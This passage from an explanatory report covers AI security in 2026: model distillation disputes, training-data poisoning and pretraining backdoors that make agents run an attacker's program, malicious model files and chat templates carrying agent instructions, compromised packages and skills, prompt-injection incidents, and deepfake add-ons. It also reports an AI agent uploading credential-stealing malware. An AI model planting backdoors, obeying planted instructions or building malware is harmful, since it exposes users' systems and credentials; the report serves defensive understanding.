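| Z.ai (Zhipu) | none | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no total given | – |

The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

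Publicity does not seem to have stopped the largest campaign. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a June letter to US lawmakers in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba, or about 640,000 a day. If the two counts are comparable, the average over the following eight weeks was at least 2.2 million a day, though better detection may account for some of the rise.

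These numbers also overstate how much training material the companies collected. Z.ai used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up answers it already had. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's replies, and kept at least some of these exchanges for training. The customers thought they were using Kimi and had not chosen to send their data to another company.

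### What the accused say

China's commerce ministry rejects the allegations. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson calls distillation a common and neutral technique and points out that American firms distil Chinese models too. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper by then. The expert Chen and Zhang quote, Tian Feng, accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused as well.

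In July, a White House adviser said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had copied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who said that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 appeared on 15 July, which would leave two weeks to train a new model. But some people had been able to use Fable earlier, which weakens his argument. Uren reports that Anthropic was *restoring* access to it after the US government lifted its export controls on 30 June.

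The American case also has a problem with dates. An advisory from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 did not come out until August 2025. The advisory also states that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data for K3, while Anthropic's September report mostly describes campaigns against its Opus models and mentions only one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model.

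Outsiders cannot easily verify Anthropic's accusations, because it has published its counts and its general grounds for attribution, such as network addresses and account details that matched particular staff, but not the underlying logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting their access to chips. Whether distillation is theft is also disputed. Experts quoted by Shen note that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, and Fortune (2026) reported the accusation alongside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

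Chinese companies have probably queried American models on a very large scale. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused DeepSeek and Moonshot, and the commerce ministry mainly defends the practice as normal. How much this has helped the companies' own models is far less certain. The US agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but a count of exchanges cannot show what a model could have done without them. A White House memo from April, reported by ASIS International, says only that distilled models can appear comparable "on select benchmarks". That would fit with the fact that open models tend to do worse on private tests.

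Anthropic noticed the traffic from these campaigns, but when it banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba moved to another. Z.ai gave up on copying Fable's hacking skills after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, then switched to models it considered less well protected. Uren doubts that governments can do much about this, because resellers in China offer access to Claude at 70% to 90% below the official price and can sell the conversations afterwards, so buyers don't need to query Claude themselves.

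### Would closing the weights protect deployed models?

If open models help attackers find flaws, developers might protect deployed models by no longer publishing weights. Some evidence supports this. In *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*, the attack that used weights succeeded on other models about one and a half times as often as the attack that used only answers. On GPT-5, the new attack transferred in up to 19% of cases, while every older method in the comparison failed, including some that need only queries. Work on open models can therefore give attackers some success against a well-defended model that they would not otherwise have.

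Without public weights, attackers would still have several other methods. Papernot and colleagues trained substitute models on the answers of closed models, and an attacker with enough money could do the same today by distillation, which doesn't itself require public weights. Black-box attacks would also still work on many systems, but attackers would have to do more of their probing where the owner can see it.

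Developers also could not take back the weights they have already published. These would probably become worse stand-ins for closed models as closed models improve, since attacks found on weaker models often fail on stronger ones. Any benefit to closed models would therefore come gradually, and would be smaller if newer models kept the old weaknesses.

A deployer that now runs an open-weight model would benefit sooner by switching to a closed one. The furniture retailer could do this without waiting for anyone else, and an attacker could then no longer download the model behind its assistant. But the retailer would depend on the closed model's developer and send it the customers' conversations, and any customer could still probe the assistant through the chat window.

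## How do shared datasets, model files and software let attackers in?

The furniture retailer's assistant depends on a public dataset, a base model, a modified version of that model from a hub, and free software written by strangers. An attacker who tampers with any of these can harm the retailer without sending the assistant a message. Security specialists call this a supply chain attack. One altered file can reach everyone who downloads it, and few of them check what is inside.

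### Web data

Developers take most of their pre-training data from the public web, where anyone can post. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could alter a dataset even after its publication. Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some addresses use expired domain names, so anyone can buy the domain and serve different pictures. For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

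Researchers bought six expired domain names from each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and logged the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a local copy of LAION-400M, they then replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image model on the result. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time. They also found that an attacker could time edits to Wikipedia so that the copies used for training would include them, even if volunteers soon reversed them.

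This attack was a demonstration. Carlini and colleagues searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the same attack, and found only a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement.

### How much poisoned text does it take?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker has to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, as researchers used to assume. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share would be 260 million tokens, which is a lot of text to plant unnoticed. In this joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. The documents taught the models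 to write gibberish after a certain phrase.

A hundred documents were too few. With 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the phrase and normal text without it. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The models in the main comparison trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which gives these shares:

- smallest model: 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035%
- largest model: 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%

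The poisoned share of the data fell by a factor of about 22, but the attack worked just as well. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to answer harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

Gibberish is a nuisance, but it does not leak data or help a criminal. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it right after pre-training. They did not test whether the gibberish behaviour would survive the training that turns a base model into a finished assistant. In their tests of another planted behaviour, a switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. Their largest model was also small by current standards. Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters.

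Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to act first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. It also argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any particular text into the training data, rather than the number of documents.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard that is for someone who posts comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of web pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text. The chance that a planted comment reaches the training data is therefore

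0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents, and Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could do this. However, they inserted the comments into saved copies of pages, so the estimate probably doesn't account for comments that a moderator or spam filter would delete. Using the same method, they ruled out online advertisements, because the crawler does not save their text.

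### Does planted behaviour survive later training?

Poisoned pretraining data can plant a backdoor in an AI agent that survives later training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. When a trigger appeared, the finished agent could run a command that downloaded and ran a program of the attacker's choice. With one trigger, ordinary text that would occur naturally in a particular company's work, the largest model ran the command for 92.7% of the test prompts.

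For that figure, Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if it ran the command at least once. An agent that ran the command in only 7% of attempts would therefore still score about 90%. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a real agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

| Study | Poisoned material | Planted behaviour | Result |
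|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents, 420,000 tokens | Gibberish after a phrase | Worked at every size up to 13 billion parameters |
| Hu and colleagues | 500,000 documents, 100 million tokens | Agent runs an attacker's program | 92.7% with an ordinary trigger, 10.5% with a rare one |
| Hu and colleagues | 2,500 documents, 500,000 tokens | The same | 1.4% with a rare trigger, in a single run |
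| Graf and colleagues | 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens | Preference for one brand over another | Clear in base models, much weaker after fine-tuning |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | 90 of 24,500 fine-tuning examples | Answers requests it should refuse | Over 90%, until clean training removed it |

Souly and colleagues reliably got models to produce gibberish, but Hu and colleagues' smaller experiment, which used a similar amount of poisoned text, hardly ever produced the harmful command. More dangerous behaviour therefore seems to need much more poisoned text, at least with a rare trigger. Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective trigger with so little poisoned text.

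In the last experiment in the table, from *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning data instead. They then removed the planted behaviour by training the model to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones. Hu and colleagues used the same preference data, but it made almost no difference to their agent, probably because those preferences concern which requests a model should refuse and have little to do with which commands an agent should run. Clean training may remove a planted behaviour only if the training data covers that kind of behaviour.

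The evidence on model size is also mixed. The harmful command worked more often in larger models, succeeding on 13.1% of prompts at 600 million parameters and 92.7% at 4 billion. But Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning left about 40% of the brand preference in their smallest model and less than 15% in one with 709 million parameters. Running such an experiment on a model as large as the leading ones would cost millions of dollars, and nobody has published one.

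A cruder attacker might simply want to make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicts clean text as the poisoned share ε of its training data grows. The relative loss Δ roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

If a model responded smoothly to poison, the exponent a would be 2, and doubling the poison would quadruple the damage. The fitted values of a were not whole numbers, and both a and C rose with model size. Halder and colleagues suggest that models learn much of what they know from rare examples, and that training that picks up more from rare examples also picks up more of the poison. This kind of damage does show up in ordinary tests.

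A planted trigger does not necessarily lower a model's benchmark scores. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. The people who assemble a dataset have the best chance of noticing poisoned text, and the developer has some chance if it searches its data. The furniture retailer has almost no chance, because it never sees the data and its own tests would reveal the trigger only if they happened to include it.

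### Downloaded weights and the files around them

Anyone who modifies a model can plant behaviour in it directly, without getting past a crawler. The retailer cannot find it by reading the weights, because the numbers have no obvious meaning. But in the cases security researchers documented in late 2026, attackers used simpler methods. A model download usually contains more than weights. It may include code that runs when someone loads the model, and a chat template, which formats each conversation as the model expects. Some file formats also leave room for unrelated data.

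Düzgün (2026) reports the broadest search in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. GGUF is the usual file format for running a language model on one's own computer. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious ones, the work of two actors. Two contained a hidden Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. The other three had altered templates that could give an agent instructions to download and run a script.

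People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times. The title calls these downloads "victims", but Düzgün concedes that one person may download a model several times, and downloading the file does not by itself start the hidden program. Five in 3.27 million is also a very low rate, though it covers only the methods Düzgün looked for, so we can infer little from it about other kinds of malicious upload.

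At least four of the five had names that advertised a model without safeguards or refusals. The original developer doesn't offer such a model, so people who want one have to get it from someone they don't know who has modified the original, which makes them easy targets.

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but that an identical copy of one file was still available on another hub, Ollama, where it had been downloaded 173 times.

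Other attackers pretend to offer a well-known model. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Pluto Security found many fake versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 on Hugging Face that mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. One of the most popular contained no neural network at all. Users who tried to chat with it would presumably have noticed, but the mining may already have begun by then.

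An AI agent can now upload malware disguised as a shared model. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), on 24 November an agent running on OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 uploaded a fake Llama model that stole passwords and keys. Fourteen seconds later, the malware ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys, which let the security company JFrog identify the agent. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

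Attackers also use hubs as free advertising for malware. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, pages meant for demonstrating models, and 1,559 GitHub repositories promoted fake video game cheats. At least one installer contained a password-stealing program. These attacks rely on people's trust in the sites and otherwise have little to do with AI.

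### Software packages

The clearest confirmed damage in 2026 came through ordinary software. LiteLLM is a free package that lets a program send requests to many companies' models in the same way. In October, attackers stole the project's GitHub access tokens using a leaked master key that nobody had revoked, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). They then published a version of LiteLLM that stole its users' credentials and installed a back door.

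*LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used the stolen tokens both to submit the malicious code and to approve it. The code went out on PyPI, the main site for Python packages, and on Docker, which distributes ready-to-run software, so anyone who updated LiteLLM in the usual way got it. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that the malicious version could also load further code from elsewhere, which let the attackers change what it did after people had installed it.

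Two other cases were similar. In September, attackers used compromised Python and JavaScript packages of MemOS, software that gives agents a memory, to collect developers' secrets (Zanki, 2026, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*). In November, two malicious releases of a framework for building agents appeared on PyPI within 33 minutes. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* reports that they searched for credentials to Microsoft's cloud and to GitHub's system for building software.

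These credentials are valuable because some of them let the thief publish another malicious package, which can steal more credentials. AI packages are good targets because a program that uses several companies' models usually holds a key for each.

### Add-ons for agents

A "skill" is an add-on, made of instructions and often code, that lets an agent do a new task. An agent may have access to its user's files and accounts, so a malicious skill can do more harm than a chatbot that gives bad answers. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes research by Zenity Labs in August 2026. Attackers had copied existing skills and added code that steals credentials. People had downloaded one family of these skills 1.7 million times.

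That is about 700 times the number of downloads of Düzgün's five models, but it may be a less reliable indicator of the number of victims. Attackers added the malicious code later, so some users may have installed a harmless version and never updated it. The agent's owner would also find it hard to notice a theft, because the skill may still work as advertised.

### Defences and their gaps

Publishers can release a file with its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Carlini and colleagues recommended this for image datasets, and six of the ten they studied adopted it. Three large datasets released later still had no hashes. Two older datasets had them, but almost none of the programs people used to download those datasets checked the hashes.

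Strict checks can also reject harmless pictures. By August 2022, 183 million of the roughly 400 million pictures in LAION-400M had changed since the dataset came out. Carlini and colleagues found nothing malicious in the sample they inspected, and many websites had only resized their pictures or gone up for sale. A user who rejected every changed picture would lose at least 45% of the dataset.

A digital signature adds proof of who issued a file, but it would not have helped LiteLLM's users much, because the attackers controlled the project's own release process. Verified publishing has a similar weakness. npm, the main site for JavaScript packages, lets projects publish through a trusted link to their code instead of a stored password. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports a flaw in this system that exposed packages with ten million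 downloads. The article, based on information from the company Bloom Security, describes what attackers could have done. It also warns that AI coding tools may make such flaws more dangerous, since they install packages themselves.

Safer file formats block some attacks completely. Programs that load the Safetensors format reject a file containing anything besides the declared weights, which would block the hidden Windows program that Düzgün found. However, models in this format still come with a chat template in a separate file, where an attacker can hide instructions to an agent.

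Scanning works best against known methods. Hugging Face showed no warning for the second fake model that the AI agent uploaded, and Düzgün's five models were still online when the scan found them. Düzgün also warns that antivirus programs miss one of the hidden programs. A hub has to scan every update, because attackers may add the harmful part after the first upload, as they did with the skills and with two of the five models. The hub itself can also be breached. Stokel-Walker notes that AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Filters for training data have to be even more thorough. If someone planted 2,500 documents and a filter caught 90% of them, 250 would remain, and that number was enough to make every model in the 2025 study write gibberish.

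Records of origin list the data, base model and packages that went into a system, ideally with a hash for each. They help most once someone has found a problem. KIberblick identified the copy on Ollama by matching its hash to the one Düzgün had published, and a company with good records could check its own systems the same way. Such records are hard to keep for open-weight models, and Casper and colleagues list model tracing among the field's unsolved technical problems. Even a complete record would not protect against poisoning that nobody has discovered.

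Hu and colleagues therefore have more confidence in controlling what an agent does than in cleaning its training data. A deployer can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it as few permissions as possible and have a person confirm risky actions. The furniture retailer could require an employee to approve any refund above $100, which would limit the losses whether the fault lay in the dataset, the weights or a skill. The approval rule would not stop a malicious package from stealing the retailer's passwords, because the package's code runs on the retailer's computers without going through the assistant.

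## Which attacks on models in use have been recorded outside the laboratory?

Researchers had published several thousand papers on AI security by 2023, according to *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023). Far fewer real attacks are on record. Attackers may rarely target AI models, or victims may not notice the attacks or not report them. These explanations are hard to tell apart because every kind of record is incomplete.

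### What the records leave out

The best-known list is the AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains with help from the public. It draws on the press, academic papers and government investigations to record cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, as *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains. In March 2026 it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Many of these incidents involve discrimination or misinformation but no attacker, so the total is a poor measure of attacks.

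The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the monitor processes articles in four-day windows, so one incident can turn into several entries if newspapers return to it months or years later. Some entries do not describe an attack on an AI system. For example, the OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026) is about AI that protected customers. *When AI Fails, What's Next* (2026) combines the OECD's collection with two others, including AIAAIC, and gets 9,705 news articles. These cover only "media-visible" incidents, so none of the three collections will include a break-in that a company keeps secret.

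Vulnerability notices have a different bias, because software makers and researchers publish them when they find a flaw, whether or not anyone has exploited it. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) assembled 7,714 "incidents" involving language models and could classify 6,639 of them. Of those, 6,297 (95%) came from vulnerability databases. A ranking of threats based on this collection therefore mostly reflects which flaws people look for and report.

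MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques, comes closer to separating theory from practice. It labels a technique "feasible" if researchers have shown that it works, "demonstrated" if someone has tried it on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. The labels don't show how often attackers have used a technique. The catalogue's case studies also need careful reading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most companies have little need for models that withstand such attacks. Its 2023 preprint took most of its examples from ATLAS and noted that academics had carried out some "real-world" attacks without malice.

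Other attacks probably go unrecorded. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that companies lack clear ways to detect model theft, model tampering and manipulated inputs, or to identify those responsible. When *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) surveyed 28 organisations, most of their security engineers could not detect attacks on machine learning, and only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem. Companies that notice an attack have had no standard way to report it, according to Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*.

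### What practitioners have seen

Surveys can uncover attacks that never made the news. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 people who work with machine learning whether anyone had ever circumvented one of their AI systems, and 24 (17.3%) said yes. The researchers also asked for a brief description of what had happened, but not everyone gave one.

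| What they described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Misleading inputs (evasion) | 3 |
| Poisoned training data | 2 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Ordinary attacks, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Only five replies, 3.6% of the sample, described an attack on the machine learning itself, and that number may be too high. Two of the three evasion cases involved self-driving cars that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. In one of the poisoning cases, a partner company's employees, whose job was to label the training data, stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them.

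The researchers recruited respondents through personal contacts and online communities, so the sample was not random. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and respondents could only report attacks they had noticed. The survey is still better evidence of how common attacks were than a count of news articles, because it includes people who had seen none.

In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access. An outsider could have carried out a white-box attack on 4.1% of the respondents' systems and a black-box attack on 34.6%. Only 6.6% said their training data was publicly accessible. The researchers concluded that academic work is "too generous with the attacker".

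Eight of 11 published black-box evasion attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range. This comparison overstates the gap because it leaves out systems with higher limits or none. Counting every system that allowed at least 100 queries raises the figure to about 29%.

The 4.1% may also understate how much public weights could help an attacker. Of the respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned models made by someone else. If the original was public, an attacker could study a model similar to the deployed one even though the company kept its own version private. The survey left out people who worked only with a product such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about the many assistants that companies now build on hosted models.

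### Do attackers need the methods in research papers?

White-box attacks usually rely on gradients, which measure how small changes to an input affect the output. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) quotes the slogan "Real attackers don't compute gradients" from Apruzzese and colleagues, a group from universities and industry. The group could not identify any real attacker who had used gradients.

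*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to software that detects network break-ins. An intruder normally has no copy of the detector and cannot send it test queries, so simple changes made blindly are more practical. However, the paper relies on the earlier finding and does not report a new search for such attackers. The finding is also weaker than the slogan suggests, because when someone develops an attack on a private copy of a model, the victim sees only a strange input and may be unable to tell how the attacker found it.

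A more convincing reason to expect simple methods is that someone who can get what an elaborate attack requires may no longer need the attack. To carry out the published attack on hospital records described earlier, a doctor or nurse would need the detector's weights. Eykholt and colleagues argue that getting these would take help from the hospital's technical staff, who could bypass the detector instead.

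Raff and colleagues turn the rarity of attacks into advice about costs. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a share p of its inputs are attacks, and a hardened model gives up z in accuracy. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the hardened model is wrong no more often on attacks than on other inputs, and that a successful attack costs as much as an ordinary mistake. Hardening then reduces losses only if

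z < A × p

If accuracy is 95% and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the hardened model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Training it may also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, so most companies would do better to spend the money elsewhere.

The result depends heavily on the assumed costs, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack. If a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake, the hardened model could give up about 0.1 points of accuracy and still be worth using. If an attack costs 100 times as much, the model could give up 8.6 points. A bank that could lose a large transfer might therefore need the hardened model, while a shop that recommends sofas would not.

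### Filters and chatbots

The recorded cases of filter evasion resemble the long contest between spammers and email companies. One respondent in Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey had watched users test comments against a site's spam and abuse filters and tell each other what got through. Another described people who spammed a hiring system to improve their strategy for job applications. These accounts are anonymous and can't be checked. Both methods require only a comment box or an application form, not a model's weights or published attack code.

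Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations, and in 2016 Twitter users fed it racist material until it produced racist tweets. Raff and colleagues describe this as poisoning by ordinary people who used no machine-learning technique.

Prompt injection also started as something people did publicly for fun. In September 2022, Twitter users found that a bot promoting remote work would follow instructions in their replies instead of its owner's. The bot was built on GPT-3, a closed OpenAI model. It could do little, so the main damage was embarrassment.

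An assistant that can read documents and send messages is a more serious target. The Korean lawyer 이광욱 (2026), in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, gives the example of an assistant summarising a business partner's document that contains a hidden instruction to send out the customer list. Researchers have found this kind of weakness in real products. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot. A single email could have made the assistant leak a company's internal data, and the attacker would have needed only an email address. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak is listed in vulnerability databases, although it is not known to have caused any losses.

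To distribute the malicious models that Düzgün found on Hugging Face, the attackers needed a public hub where anyone can upload a model. The download counts do not show whether any agent carried out the hidden instructions.

### Theft through an assistant's connections

Stealing an assistant's credentials may be an easier way to get a company's data than manipulating the assistant. In August 2025 intruders used stolen access tokens from Drift, a chatbot for sales websites, to copy customer records from Salesforce, where many of Drift's clients kept them. Google's security analysts estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The theft did not depend on the chatbot's model, so keeping the model closed would not have prevented it. The damage spread because so many companies had connected Drift to their records.

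Anthropic and OpenAI have also accused outsiders of distillation, which they allegedly did by copying models' abilities using accounts that let them query the models but not access their weights.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, calls it the biggest hack in the history of cryptocurrency. On 2 November, 이광욱 thought the attackers had probably used AI hacking tools. Binance published its findings the next day and described a more ordinary attack, except for one step.

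The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet development team tried to install an AI coding tool. According to *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026), he clicked a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, a free program that installs other software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but by then the attackers knew what he worked on and who his colleagues were.

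*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that someone posing as a project director at an invented company then contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, in September. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies. By 3 November the attackers had lost access to about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total stolen. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies it.

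The first engineer was looking for the coding tool, but the infection came from an advertisement and a fake copy of an ordinary program. Landymore's headline overstates the tool's role by attributing the infection to "vibe coding", which means letting an AI write one's software.

The internal AI tool matters more. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that it was the only new part of the Binance hack (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, 2026). The other steps were a tampered installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy code, and Segal said that "none of it required a model." He called the hack the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a victim's own AI.

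There was at least one smaller precedent, which did depend on a public package. In August 2025 attackers tampered with Nx, a free package for building software, and their malware prompted the AI coding assistants on victims' computers to search for passwords and keys.

Segal does not explain what Binance's tool did for the attackers. They may not have had to manipulate it, since they already controlled an engineer's computer and an internal tool normally accepts commands from whoever is logged in. They might also have reached the two developers' systems without it, so it is unclear how much the tool contributed to the loss.

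Public weights and published attack code played no evident role in the theft. Free software played a small role, because the first engineer trusted a copy of Homebrew from an advertisement, but criminals also disguise malware as commercial programs. The attackers mainly needed an employee's access and whatever the AI tool could reach through it. 이광욱 recommends that companies check what an account is doing as well as who has logged in, and give an AI tool only the permissions its task requires. This advice applies equally to open-weight and closed models.

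Segal also notes that such attacks may go unrecorded because an employee who reports a suspicious coding test has to admit to using a company laptop to interview for another job. He suggests that employers promise in advance not to punish anyone who makes such a report, and that engineers run strangers' code only on a disposable virtual machine.

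## What has wider access done to sexual imagery, fraud and propaganda?

Unlike the attacks described so far, misuse can harm people who have nothing to do with AI. Sexual images made without the subject's consent are the best-documented example, because many people who build models for this purpose share them on public hubs, where researchers can count them.

### How a small add-on replaced skilled work

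People could fake nude photographs long before AI, but each convincing fake took skill and work. An open-weight image model removes most of that work. It has learned from a vast number of captioned pictures how bodies, clothes and light look. It usually hasn't learned what a particular private person looks like, but someone can train it on a few photographs of that person. This training leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts only a small set of extra numbers, stored in a separate file. Anyone who downloads that file and the base model can then make as many pictures of the person as they like.

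*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found that many uploaders reported training their models on as few as 20 photographs. One online tutorial advertised that training takes 15 minutes on a home computer. The researchers did not test these claims because they chose, for ethical reasons, not to make any deepfakes. Closed image models usually have filters that make such images harder to produce.

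### Counting models that imitate real people

Hawkins and colleagues first counted the models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a hub popular with makers of AI images, and found 34,439 by the end of 2024. People had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since the hub opened in November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. Some of the models depicted people who were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

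The researchers then labelled by hand 15,349 of the more widely used models from two families of open-weight image models on Civitai and Hugging Face, based on their names and descriptions. Of these, 2,083 imitated a real person, and 96% of those depicted women.

Nobody knows how many pictures people have made with these models, or how many of the pictures are sexual. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and 0.2% "nude". But Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags. The study also did not cover any models that people exchange privately.

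Better open models seem to have increased the supply of tools for imitating real people. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, when a company released the newer of the two model families. By December, 44% of the add-ons for that family on Civitai imitated real people.

Removing the models from one hub does not get rid of them. When Civitai later banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, users reuploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one user who shared more than a dozen add-ons for making nude pictures of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior judge. Hugging Face forbids sexual content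 made without consent and had removed some similar add-ons after investigations in 2025. Many others remained, and most of the uploaders Transformer had identified the year before still seemed to have accounts.

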